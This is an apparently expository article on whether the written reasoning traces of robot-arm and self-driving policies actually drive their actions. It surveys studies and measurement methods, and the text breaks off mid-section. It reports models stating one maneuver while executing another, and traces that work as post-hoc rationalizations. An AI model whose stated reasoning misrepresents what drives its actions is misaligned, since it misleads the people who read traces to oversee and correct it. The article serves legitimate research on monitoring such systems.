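# Chain-of-thought faithfulness in robot policies: what carries over from language models

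## What faithfulness means and how a robot policy reasons before acting

A model's chain of thought is faithful if the reasoning it writes before its output reflects the process that produced the output. Researchers first raised the question of faithfulness about language models, which write some reasoning and then an answer, and it now also applies to models that control robots and cars. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs motion for a robot arm or a car. Some VLAs first write text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then compute an action with that text as one of their inputs. Such a VLA is a reasoning policy ("policy" is the robotics term for whatever turns observations into actions).

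A driving model approaching a stretch where the right side of its lane is closed writes that it will decelerate and steer slightly left, then outputs a trajectory that holds its speed and goes straight. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* and report that stated and executed actions disagreed in 50 to 97% of rare driving scenarios, depending on the model. Their criterion is strict, since a single stated action missing from the trajectory counts as disagreement. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 300 times on 100 recorded scenes. In 37.9% of the cases where the model wrote that it would stop, the planned path continued. This criterion is also strict, since the planned speed has to fall below 0.5 metres per second by the end of the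 prediction, and a later stop counts as a failure. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked by hand whether the trajectories of the later Alpamayo 1.5 matched its reasoning. They kept only the 100 traces that described the scene correctly and proposed a safe and sensible maneuver, and in 26 of those the trajectory did not carry out the maneuver.

The design can also work as intended. In an example from NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model writes a correct trace at an all-way stop and yields to the vehicles that entered the intersection before it. Based on such cases, developers offer the trace as a means of oversight. As *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes, a person can read the plan and correct it if it is wrong. This use assumes that the text is related to the motion.

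### Faithful reasoning and functional reasoning

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the robot's action. Comparing the trace's words with the robot's motion is not enough to settle whether the trace is faithful. A trace is functional if it improves task performance. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for robot policies and treats the two properties as separate, so a trace can have either one without the other.

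A self-driving car might drive better when it writes out a reasoning trace before acting only because the extra words give the network more steps of computation. The trace would then be functional, but its content would not explain the car's actions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in a language model by replacing the trace with rows of dots. The dots did not raise accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain why reasoning helped that model.

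The closest evidence from driving is less clear. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples, one trained only on annotated demonstrations and one trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. An annotator judged whether the two versions' traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The further-trained version often came closer to the human driver's path even when its trace had stayed the same or got worse, so a better trajectory is not evidence of a truer trace. The comparison does not establish that the traces were false or that they improved the driving.

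The best evidence for the opposite combination, in which the answer depends on the trace but the trace does little or nothing for accuracy, comes from text. The language model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 42% without a trace and 43% with one on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil-service examination. Yet cutting the trace short changed the answers more on LogiQA than on any of the other seven tasks except a set of algebra problems. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, writing a trace lowered accuracy by almost five points, but the answers still depended on the trace more than they did on four tasks where it helped. This dependence shows that the model did not ignore what it wrote, but it does not fully establish faithfulness, since a model may use its text in a way that a reader would not guess.

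Some robotics researchers use the word differently. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) define "embodied CoT faithfulness" as the expectation that the robot's actions bring about the outcomes in its written plan. In their example, the plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the gripper closes on the cream cheese. The policy may have produced the action without using the text, or it may have used the text but made an error in execution. Wu and colleagues found that the text plans were entirely correct on tasks that resembled the training data, and that most failures came from the part of the model that generates motion.

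A match between trace and action is also ambiguous. A policy might decide to brake from the image alone and still write a suitable reason before acting. The trace would then be a post-hoc rationalization, meaning reasoning that justifies a decision made without it. Foutter and colleagues therefore call agreement between trace and action necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The soup can example suggests that even "necessary" is a little too strong, because an arm can miss even when the trace is faithful.

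### The Embodied Chain-of-Thought trace

Writing in text before acting entered VLAs with Zawalski and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their policy controls a robot arm, and before the tokens that encode motion it fills in a fixed series of fields:

- TASK, the instruction in other words
- PLAN, the steps that will complete the task
- SUBTASK, the step that is due now
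- MOVE, a short command for the next movement, such as a direction
- GRIPPER, the position of the gripper in the camera image
- OBJECTS, the objects in view and where they are in the image

The fields run from general to concrete, and the concrete ones appear to contribute most to performance. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports training the same model on one type of field at a time, starting from a success rate of 19.0% on a simulated benchmark. Training on the goal alone lowered the rate by 1.2 percentage points, while training on a description of the movement raised it by 4.1 and training on a path of points for the gripper raised it by 4.8. High-level fields helped only when combined with concrete fields like these.

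One failed run in Zawalski and colleagues' work is an example of robot reasoning that is faithful but not functional. The trace misidentified a hammer as a screwdriver, and the action went wrong in the same way. The trace didn't help with the task, but it matched what the arm did and shows an engineer where to look for the fault. Agreement in one run doesn't prove that the action depended on the trace. Correcting the trace gave stronger evidence. Trinh and colleagues report that when Zawalski and colleagues rewrote the trace using human feedback and fed it back to the policy, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

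Zawalski and colleagues also concede that the policy could deviate from its own plan. The reason is visible in the way a reasoning policy divides its work. Write o for the observation, z for the trace and a for the action. The policy then has the form

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z, o)

The first factor is the probability of a trace given the observation, and the second is the probability of an action given both the trace and the observation. When the policy runs, it samples the trace z and then the action a. In a driving model, the observation usually includes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a driving instruction.

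The second factor conditions the action on the trace z, so the trace can affect the action, but it doesn't have to. The equation is an identity of probability theory and holds for any policy that produces a trace and an action, however weakly the two are related. In one limiting case, p(a | z, o) equals p(a | o) for every trace, and a person could delete the text or reverse its meaning without changing how the robot acts. In the opposite case, p(a | z, o) equals p(a | z), so the scene affects the action only through the trace. Foutter and colleagues model a fully faithful policy as a staged version of this second case. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image cannot restore the original choice by another route.

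Actual policies fall somewhere between, and there is reason to expect many of them to depend more on the observation than on the reasoning. A car's speed and the view ahead often suffice to predict the next few seconds of a human driver's path, so a network that learns to imitate such paths can reduce its error by using o and making little use of z. Lanham and colleagues point out that a language model samples its reasoning before its answer, but this order does not make the reasoning a cause of the answer. How much z matters therefore has to be measured for each model. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that, in a driving simulator, inserting text that called for braking into the trace made Alpamayo 1.5 slow down. The effects of such edits were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1, although both models have the form above.

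### Three routes from text to motion

The equation also doesn't specify the mechanism by which the text affects the motion, which differs between designs. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) uses driving models that cover the main arrangements.

The most direct way to connect a reasoning trace to an action is to generate the action as further tokens in the same context. AutoVLA, a driving model, does this with a codebook in which each token stands for a small piece of vehicle motion, so any edit to the trace changes the sequence the model continues from. Zawalski and colleagues' arm policy works the same way. DeepThinkVLA, the arm policy that Trinh and colleagues study, is a variant. It writes a trace and then produces an action chunk, a sequence of ten motor commands generated in one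 pass. It then runs again, with a new trace before each chunk. When the instruction is to turn on a stove, the trace locates the stove and its knob, records that the arm is close by, and ends with the order to turn the knob.

Other policies generate motion with an action expert, a separate network that turns the language model's internal state into movement. It is often a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a trajectory. The Alpamayo models work this way, as does ERVLA, the arm model from *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*. ERVLA's action expert reads the language model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token the language model has processed. Such a cache has entries for image tokens as well as words, so an action expert can use the images and ignore the trace. Wagner and colleagues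 raise this possibility for Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2.

ORION, another driving model, has a narrower channel between its reasoning and its planner. It works through several rounds of questions and answers about the scene, but its planner receives a single planning embedding instead of the written text. The language model computes this embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the trace can affect the car's driving only by changing those numbers.

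Some driving systems write out reasoning but fall outside the definition of a reasoning policy. Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive because its planning component does not take the reasoning as an input, so editing the text could not change the path. ERVLA is also an exception, because it learns from reasoning traces during training but then acts without writing one, which leaves no trace to test for faithfulness. It skips the trace because long traces made its errors accumulate.

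### The tests from language models

Most tests of faithfulness interfere with the trace, or with the input, and watch the output. The main ones are these:

- The truncation test cuts the trace off early and checks whether the output changes: had the model settled on its output before the reasoning was complete?
- The inserted-error test puts a false statement into the trace and checks whether the output follows it: does the model use what the trace states?
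- The paraphrase test rewords the trace without changing its meaning and checks whether the output stays the same: does the effect come from the meaning or from the particular wording?
- The filler test replaces the trace with empty symbols such as dots: does the trace help only by giving the model more computation?
- The biasing-feature test adds a cue to the input that shifts the output although it is no good reason for it: does the trace mention the cue?
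- Checks for post-hoc rationalization look for a decision that the model reaches without the trace: does the reasoning merely justify it?

Lanham and colleagues introduced the first four entries in the list as a set for language models. They used truncation and inserted errors to check for post-hoc reasoning, so the entries overlap. Turpin and colleagues are the usual reference for biasing features. According to Mayumu and colleagues' summary, they showed that a chain of thought can track spurious cues that the stated rationale leaves out. More recently, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) added to this family of tests by applying seven interventions, some harmless and some adversarial, to the reasoning of several open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic.

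These tests are better at detecting unfaithful traces than at confirming faithful ones. Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one way a trace can be unfaithful, and they do not treat a pass as conclusive. If cutting the trace changes the answer, the model used the text in some way, but the trace may still omit a consideration that mattered more.

### LIBERO and Alpamayo

LIBERO, one of two testbeds that recur in the robot versions of these experiments, is a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Its four standard suites of ten tasks differ in how much the robot depends on the instruction to identify the task. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In LIBERO-Spatial, the instruction specifies which of two identical bowls to pick up, and in LIBERO-Object, which item to put in a basket. In LIBERO-Long, where most tasks have several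 parts, the scene largely determines the task, so a policy that ignored its trace would be most likely to go unnoticed there.

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of open driving models, which write a "chain of causation", typically one sentence that gives a driving decision and its cause, and then output a trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters and plans 6.4 seconds ahead. Accounts differ on how its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, was trained, which affects comparisons between the two. Manalu and colleagues describe Alpamayo-R1 as trained only on demonstrations, with reinforcement learning added in version 1.5, whereas Yu and colleagues write that Alpamayo-R1 already used reinforcement learning to align reasoning and action. The released model may not have been trained with the published recipe.

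## Measuring the effect of reasoning on continuous motion

Tests on language models are easy to score. Lanham and colleagues edited a reasoning trace and checked whether the model still picked the same multiple-choice option, so each trial ended in a yes or a no. A reasoning policy instead outputs numbers, such as waypoints for a car or a seven-part command for an arm, and almost any disturbance changes them a little. Trinh and colleagues took a trace that DeepThinkVLA had just written and fed it back, unaltered, through the route they use for edited traces. The next action still changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest translation component (0.092). They checked only one state, but the result shows that motion can change even when the trace has not been edited. Researchers therefore need to measure how far the motion changed and have a scale for judging that distance.

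### Four measures of change

The L1 distance between two action vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their components. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare the action an arm policy takes after part of its trace with the action it takes after the whole trace. Researchers can compute it at every control step, and it needs only the two outputs. However, the sum combines unlike quantities. DeepThinkVLA's commands have three components for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper, so the result depends on how the designers scaled each one. In a hypothetical case, one edit to the trace changes only the gripper component, from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), and another changes each of the other six components by 0.2. The second edit produces the larger distance, 1.2 against 1, though the first determines whether the arm holds the object.

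For cars, the usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of two trajectories. For trajectories a and b with T waypoints each,

ADE(a, b) = (1/T) Σ ‖a_t − b_t‖

where ‖a_t − b_t‖ is the straight-line distance between the two waypoints for time t. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the last two waypoints only. Foutter and colleagues use ADE in the conventional way, to compare a predicted path with the path a human driver took. Manalu and colleagues instead compare two trajectories from the same model, one computed with its original trace and one with an edited trace.

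The conventional use measures how well the model drives, while Manalu and colleagues' use measures how much the motion depends on the text. The two results can differ widely. Suppose a model's path runs 1 m to the left of the recorded path, and editing the text moves it to 1 m to the right. The error against the recorded path is still 1 m, although the edit moved the model's path by 2 m.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning traces with a fixed trace that usually didn't fit the scene. On a task with discrete answers, such as which way to turn to leave a car park, the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. On a task where the model outputs waypoints, average displacement error (ADE) against the recorded path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 m. This small rise doesn't show that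 the waypoints barely moved, because waypoints can move a long way and still be about as far from the recorded path. The tasks also differ in more than their output format. In the car-park task, the trace ends by stating the decision, so the model can copy it, but the trace in the other task doesn't contain the waypoints.

Lin and colleagues also measured dependence through probability. In the notation used earlier for a policy, their score is

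log p(a | z, o) − log p(a | z′, o)

where a is the correct action from the dataset, z is the trace and z′ is padding of the same length. The average was 1.81 on the car-park task, which is about a sixfold difference in probability if the logarithm is natural. On the waypoint task it was 0.09, or about 9%. So the waypoints probably did depend less on the trace, as the ADE figures had suggested but could not establish.

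A log-probability can reveal a shift too small to change the chosen action. But it tracks only one action, so an edit that moves the model from one wrong turn to another may leave the log-probability unchanged. This measure also requires a model that assigns probabilities to actions. AutoVLA and similar models do this because they generate motion as tokens, but a diffusion action expert produces sample trajectories and doesn't readily give the probability of a particular one.

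Task success over whole episodes is the measure closest to what a robot's user cares about, but it is also the coarsest. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, used a second network to steer DeepThinkVLA toward correct statements while it wrote its traces. Over 1,509 simulated episodes, the success rate barely changed, from 78.86% to 78.26%, but 145 episodes ended differently. With steering, 68 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures, and the success rate reflects only the difference of nine. Some of the 145 may have flipped by chance, and a repeat run without steering would show how many.

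Karnik and colleagues also replaced the traces in 100 episodes with correct reasoning, reversed claims, gibberish or nothing. Depending on the replacement, the gripper command differed from the original run in 18.6 to 26.7% of the edited action chunks, but the success rate didn't change detectably. With 100 episodes, the confidence intervals excluded only effects larger than about ten percentage points, so a moderate effect on success remains possible. Trinh and colleagues used a larger sample of 600 episodes per condition. Success rates are also uninformative when a policy almost never fails. DeepThinkVLA succeeds in nearly every episode of standard LIBERO, so Karnik and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus, a harder version with altered textures, lighting and distracting objects.

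### Subtracting the response to a paraphrase

Even a good distance measure doesn't separate a policy's response to the meaning of an edit from its response to any change of wording. In *VLADriveBench*, a trace with an instruction to brake shortened ORION's predicted path by 0.437 m on average, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m. Without the shuffled version, a researcher would have attributed the shortening to the meaning of the instruction.

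Manalu and colleagues correct for this with a paraphrase of the original trace, which a language model writes for each scene. They compute

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is a distance between trajectories, such as ADE. All three trajectories come from the same scene and the same random seed. The edited and paraphrased traces also enter the model by the same route, so a disturbance like the one Trinh and colleagues found should largely cancel out.

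The formula subtracts one distance from another and ignores the direction in which each path moved. If the edit moves the path 0.5 m to the left and the paraphrase moves it 0.5 m to the right, the effect is zero, although the two paths are 1 m apart. Any such error is an underestimate, because ADE obeys the triangle inequality and the effect therefore can't exceed the distance between the edited and paraphrased trajectories. The effect is negative when the paraphrase moves the path more than the edit does.

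If the paraphrase slightly changes the meaning, subtracting its effect also removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. A paraphrase is also fluent text of the usual kind, so it is a good control for a reversed decision but a poor one for an empty trace, which may disturb the model simply because it is unusual.

### The camera-blanking scale

An effect in metres is hard to compare across models, partly because the models predict over different lengths of time. A car that drives 0.2 m/s slower than planned is 0.4 m behind after 2 seconds and almost 1.3 m behind after 6.4 seconds. Manalu and colleagues therefore also blank the same model's camera images and measure how far the trajectory moves. They then express the effect of an edit as a share of that distance. Blanking moved the trajectories by 2.37 to 3.28 m ADE on average, depending on the model and dataset.

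An invented example shows both steps. An edit moves a model's path by 0.5 m, a paraphrase of the original trace moves it by 0.2 m, and blanking the cameras moves it by 3 m. Then

effect = 0.5 m − 0.2 m = 0.3 m

0.3 m / 3 m = 0.1

Changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path a tenth as far as blanking the cameras did. This doesn't mean that reasoning accounts for a tenth of the decision, because blanking is not an upper limit and the shares for text and vision need not add up to one. With black images, the model still receives the car's recent motion, and it may behave oddly because it has rarely or never seen such input. The response to blanking also varies between models. A shift of 0.3 m would be 13% of a 2.37 m response but 9% of a 3.28 m response, so a low share can come from weak use of the text or strong use of the cameras. In Manalu and colleagues' experiments, even the strongest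 edit that changed a trace's meaning moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking did.

### What an average can hide

Manalu and colleagues report these effects as means over scenes, and very different behaviour can produce the same mean. Suppose, in another invented example, that an edit moves one model's path by 0.5 m in each of ten scenes. For a second model, the edit has no effect in nine scenes and moves the path by 5 m, more than the width of a traffic lane, in the tenth. Both means are 0.5 m, but the second model's tenth scene may be the one that matters to someone who wants to correct a car by editing its trace. The medians, 0.5 m and 0 m, distinguish the two models, as does the share of scenes in which the path moves by more than, say, 1 m.

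Another remedy is to analyze difficult scenes separately, but the choice of scenes can bias the result. Karnik and colleagues steered Alpamayo 1.5's traces in a driving simulator. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not statistically significant. In the 300 clips they reported as challenging, where the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path, the rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. The published rates imply that collisions in the other 588 clips rose slightly, from 98 to 104.

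Selecting clips on which the baseline did badly favours any method tested afterwards, because some of those runs went badly by chance and would go better on a repeat. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement here, because when Karnik and colleagues chose the best of four complete traces on the same 300 clips, the collision rate stayed at 15.33%. Selecting the clips with a separate baseline run would remove this doubt.

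### Sampling noise

A diffusion action expert starts from random noise, so two runs on identical images and text give different trajectories. A researcher who compares one run from before the text is edited with one from after may be measuring only this randomness.

One solution is to fix the random seed so that both runs start from the same noise. *VLADriveBench* does this and adds a control called a self-splice, which uses the injection mechanism to replace the model's trace with an identical copy. In single-prediction comparisons, this control produced a difference of exactly zero, so any difference after a real edit came from the text. However, a fixed seed shows the effect for only one draw of the noise, and the effect might differ for another. The benchmark therefore repeats its main comparison with seven seeds at 38 points along a route. It calculates significance from the seven seeds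 instead of the 266 predictions, which is sensible because neighbouring predictions in a run resemble each other, so they are not independent evidence.

Researchers can also sample several trajectories for each trace and compare the sets. In an example from Karnik and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 approaches a yellow left-turn arrow, but its trace refers to the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted a trace that called for stopping, the minimum ADE over six samples fell from 8.83 to 2.02 m. Minimum ADE counts only the sample closest to the recorded path, so it could have fallen just as far if one trajectory had stopped and the other five had ignored the new text. It shows whether the model produces the right motion in at least one sample, but measuring how reliably the text controls the motion requires all six.

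### One sentence, several motions

A written plan such as "slow down for the pedestrian" fits both gentle and hard braking, so two trajectories can be metres apart and both follow it. Yet a shift of less than a metre may take the car past an obstacle on the wrong side. Wu and colleagues address this by comparing the written plan with the physical outcome of the actions, but many outcomes come too late to be used to judge a single prediction.

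A signed measure at least preserves the direction of a change. *VLADriveBench* records the change in the car's predicted forward position after 2 seconds. For Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty urban road, text about a car in the way changed this position by −0.391 m, and text calling for acceleration changed it by +0.083 m. ADE would have reported both changes as positive distances, hiding that each was in the direction the text implied.

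Karnik and colleagues instead use a threshold to get a yes-or-no measure. When DeepThinkVLA's trace includes a statement that the arm will grasp or release something, they check whether the gripper's fingers move more than 2 mm in the matching direction during the next action chunk. The unsteered policy's fingers did so in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and made no movement above the threshold in 76.1%. Some of the 76.1% may not be failures, because a gripper that already holds an object has little further to close, and an arm that is still approaching should wait before moving its fingers.

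Their rule for cars has a different weakness. It compares the speed just before a statement about braking with the lowest of three readings over the next second, and counts any decrease as compliance. Because it uses the lowest reading, it will often count ordinary fluctuations in speed as braking. Applying the same rule to statements that don't mention braking would show how often this happens.

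Broad categories can also overstate how well the text and motion agree. *VLADriveBench* assigns the text and the motion each a set of acceptable labels (accelerate, maintain, decelerate) and counts a match if the sets overlap. At 2 to 4 metres per second, the motion of both Alpamayo models was "maintain" in all but one of several thousand cases, whether the text called for speeding up or slowing down, so the matches came from the overlap between the sets.

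*CausalDriveBench* (2026) uses a more demanding measure, CF-ADE. It changes the scene instead of the trace, for example by removing a vehicle, and measures the distance from the model's path to a synthesized path that would suit the changed scene. This tests whether the model's new path is suitable as well as whether it changed. But the synthesized path is one of several acceptable ones, so a model that brakes a little earlier would score worse without having made a mistake. Deciding when the path should change is also hard. About 7% of the cases that the benchmark's question generator had marked as requiring a new path did not require one, because something else in the scene still constrained the car.

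### Open-loop and closed-loop readouts

An open-loop evaluation compares the policy's predicted motion with a recorded path or another prediction, without carrying out the motion. In a closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts, receives new camera images and acts again. The same edit can have very different measured effects in the two settings. In *VLADriveBench*, the text about a car in the way shortened Alpamayo 1.5's predicted path by about 0.39 m at 2 seconds. When the researchers let the model drive and inserted the text at every step, the car was 2.1 m behind its baseline after 2 seconds, 10.2 m after 4 seconds and 20.1 m after 5.9 seconds. Each prediction started from a car that had already slowed, so the effects accumulated. These effects may be larger than they would be on real roads, because the model was trained on real footage and may rely less on simulated images.

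A small effect on single predictions does not necessarily accumulate as the car drives. Text that called for acceleration had a small but reliable effect on single predictions, but after 5.9 seconds of driving, the car was only 0.2 m ahead of its baseline (confidence interval −0.6 to +1.1 m). The self-splice control had fallen 0.6 m behind by then, so an effect of this size could not be detected.

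The result also depends on how often the researcher applies the edit. Trinh and colleagues repeat their edit each time DeepThinkVLA writes a new trace, so the policy never acts on a trace it has corrected. In Zawalski and colleagues' experiment, humans made one correction per run. After a single edit, the policy may write a correct trace again from the next image. But if the arm has already moved towards the wrong object, the next trace may continue the mistake because it describes the arm's new position.

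How long an edited plan lasts may depend on how the policy handles earlier text. In 1,110 episodes of robot data, Duan and colleagues found that only 8.4% of the plan changed from one time step to the next on average. A policy that writes a new plan from each image may therefore soon return to the original plan after an edit. Their system reuses text from earlier steps to save time, so a false plan could last longer.

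Closed-loop results are also harder to attribute to the text. After the first altered action, the edited and unedited runs receive different images, so later differences in motion reflect both the text and the new view. An open-loop comparison isolates the effect of the text by keeping the scene fixed, but it can't show whether the robot would have recovered.

The choice of measure follows from the question:

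| Question | Suitable measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text affect the motion at all? | L1 distance or ADE between the policy's own outputs, open-loop | The unedited trace, inserted by the same route with the same seed |
| Does the meaning of the text matter? | Paraphrase-subtracted ADE | Blanked cameras, for scale |
| Does the motion change as the text demands? | Signed displacement, or movement past a threshold | Text that demands the opposite |
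| Does the trace make the correct action more probable? | Change in log-probability | Padding of equal length |
| Does an edit change what the robot achieves? | Task success or distance travelled, closed-loop | Matched episodes with the unedited trace |
| Does reasoning improve the policy? | Task success, or ADE against a recorded path | The same policy without a trace |

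## Truncation: acting on part of the reasoning or none of it

The truncation test cuts a reasoning trace short to see whether the output changes. In language models, the results vary widely by task. Robotics adds a complication, because several policies trained on reasoning traces perform about as well when they don't write one.

### Early answering in language models

Lanham and colleagues call the test early answering. In 2023 they ran it on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight multiple-choice tasks that ranged from school science to algebra word problems. For each question they sampled 100 traces, averaging four sentences each. They asked the model to answer with none of the trace and with the trace cut off after each sentence, then counted how often these early answers matched the answer after the whole trace.

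Lanham and colleagues plot the match rate against the share of the trace that remains, and summarize the result by the area over the curve (AOC). If no cut changes any answer, the match rate is always 100% and the AOC is 0. In an invented example, a model gives the same answer as with its full four-sentence trace in 40% of cases with no trace, and in 50, 70, 90 and 100% of cases after one, two, three and four sentences. If straight lines connect these points, the AOC is 0.30. A higher AOC means that later sentences changed the answer more often, so less of the reasoning was post-hoc.

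The AOC ranged from 0.44 on AQuA, the algebra problems, to 0.02 on ARC Easy, which has school science questions. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on ARC Easy and two other science sets.

Part of this spread reflects how well the model did without reasoning. On ARC Easy it scored 96% both with and without a trace, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of the questions, regardless of how the model used the trace. On AQuA, where the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, far more of the answers could change. The results across model sizes are consistent with this. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, where Lanham and colleagues could set the difficulty, the trace changed fewer answers when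 the sums were easier or the model was larger.

The traces almost always ended by stating the chosen answer, so cutting the last sentence can change the model's answer simply because it has nothing left to copy. On AQuA, the match rate stayed low until the final two sentences. Lanham and colleagues read this as a sign that little of the reasoning was post-hoc. That is plausible for algebra, where the result often isn't available until the last calculation.

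Removing a trace also removes the computation that the network performs while processing it. Lanham and colleagues used a filler test to separate the effect of this computation from that of the trace's text. They replaced the trace with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest trace they had sampled for each question. The dots did not improve accuracy, and on some tasks longer strings lowered it slightly, perhaps because such input was absent from the model's training data. The test can't show whether the model does some unstated work while it writes real sentences, so that could still happen.

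Lanham and colleagues also point out that a low AOC doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, because reasoning produced after a decision can still correctly describe how the model reached it. They had no independent access to the model's internal process, so they couldn't verify the test's results.

### From changed answers to changed probabilities

Later work broadened the edits, as von Recum and colleagues did in 2026 with their seven interventions on open-weight reasoning models. The way of reading the effect has also become finer. Early answering registers a cut only if the model's preferred option changes, whereas a log-probability version tracks how likely the final answer becomes as the trace grows. Write x for the question, z₁…zᵢ for the first i sentences of the trace and a for the answer after the full trace. Sentence i then contributes

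sᵢ = log p(a | x, z₁…zᵢ) − log p(a | x, z₁…zᵢ₋₁)

and the contributions add up to the difference between the full trace and no trace.

In an invented example, the final answer has a probability of 0.55 with no trace, 0.66 after one sentence, 0.66 after two and 0.99 after three. The same option is the most probable throughout, so early answering measures no effect and the AOC is 0. The sentences' contributions, measured as changes in the natural log of the probability, are 0.18, 0 and 0.41, so the third sentence mattered most.

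Lin and colleagues' score for driving models, described in the previous section, compares only the two ends of this scale, a full trace and padding of the same length. Measuring a probability gives finer detail than checking whether the answer changes, but the result is harder to interpret. The probability can rise because the text made the model more confident in a choice it had already made, so a positive score is weaker evidence against post-hoc reasoning than a changed answer.

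### Making a robot arm act early

Duan and colleagues adapted the test for robot arms while trying to make a robot policy faster. The original Embodied Chain-of-Thought (ECoT) policy writes its reasoning fields one after another and needed about 5 seconds per control step on a single graphics card. Their system, Fast ECoT, generates the fields in parallel, using text from the previous step as context, and needed 2.2 seconds. An asynchronous version, which outputs each action as soon as it is ready and updates the reasoning in the background, needed 0.7 seconds. Duan and colleagues wanted to know whether either shortcut weakened the connection between text and motion, since both could.

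They force the policy to act after only the first i reasoning steps, where a step is one field of the trace, such as the plan or the list of visible objects. The action-faithfulness score is the L1 distance between this early action and the action after all N steps:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

Here Aᵢ is the early action and A is the action after the complete trace. The index i runs from 0, where the policy has written nothing, to N, where the two actions are the same and the score is zero. A high score means that the missing fields would have changed the action, which Duan and colleagues treat as a sign of faithfulness. The score needs no rule for when an action counts as changed. However, it registers any change in the action, including changes unrelated to the content of the missing fields.

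On LIBERO, Duan and colleagues plotted the score for each field, averaged over 1,000 control steps. Fast ECoT scored close to the original policy for most fields. It scored slightly lower where the cut removed the visible objects, perhaps because these change often and Fast ECoT works from text that is one step old. The asynchronous version generally scored lower, which they attribute to a longer delay between reasoning and action.

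If the score measures dependence on the text, the asynchronous policy depended on its text less than the original did. But it succeeded in 77.5% of episodes on average, compared with 70.3% for the original and 80.0% for the ordinary version of Fast ECoT. The score and the success rate can therefore move in opposite directions. The comparison doesn't show that weaker dependence is an advantage, because each average covers 400 episodes and the versions differ in timing as well as in their use of text.

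### The low score when the policy writes nothing

Duan and colleagues found a notably low score when the policy wrote no reasoning, meaning its action was close to the one it chose after a full trace. Some partial traces moved the action further than an empty one did, although one would expect the most severe cut to move it furthest.

Duan and colleagues suggest that the policy likely kept the ability to act without reasoning from OpenVLA, the VLA it descends from, which outputs actions directly and whose training did not require reasoning. Their training settings are compatible with this explanation, but the ability would have had to survive extensive training with reasoning. They started from a checkpoint that already wrote ECoT traces and trained it for another 200,000 steps with reasoning dropout, which leaves the trace out of some training examples, set to zero. Every LIBERO example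 therefore included a trace, so the policy cannot have learned to act without one during that stage.

The low score has at least two other possible causes. One is that the image and the instruction may be enough to determine the next movement on many LIBERO tasks. The actions without a trace and after a full trace would then agree because both are right, much as the language model's answers agreed on ARC Easy.

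The scores for partial traces may also be too high. For a policy that has always acted after complete traces, a trace that stops after the plan is unfamiliar input, which could disturb the action regardless of what the missing text would have added. An empty trace would disturb it less, because it resembles the input OpenVLA was trained on. If so, the high scores in the middle of the curve would be partly an artefact and weak evidence about faithfulness.

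These explanations could all be true, and two experiments could help separate them. The first would repeat the test on a policy that started from a vision-language model with no earlier training on actions alone, to show how much OpenVLA contributes. The second would train a policy on traces cut at random points. Partial traces would then be familiar to the policy, so any remaining effect of a cut would more likely come from the missing content.

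### Policies that learn from reasoning and run without it

A robot has to wait while its policy generates reasoning, so several groups have tried to keep the benefits of reasoning without generating it at run time. Their results are also an extreme test of truncation, because the policy acts without a trace for whole episodes.

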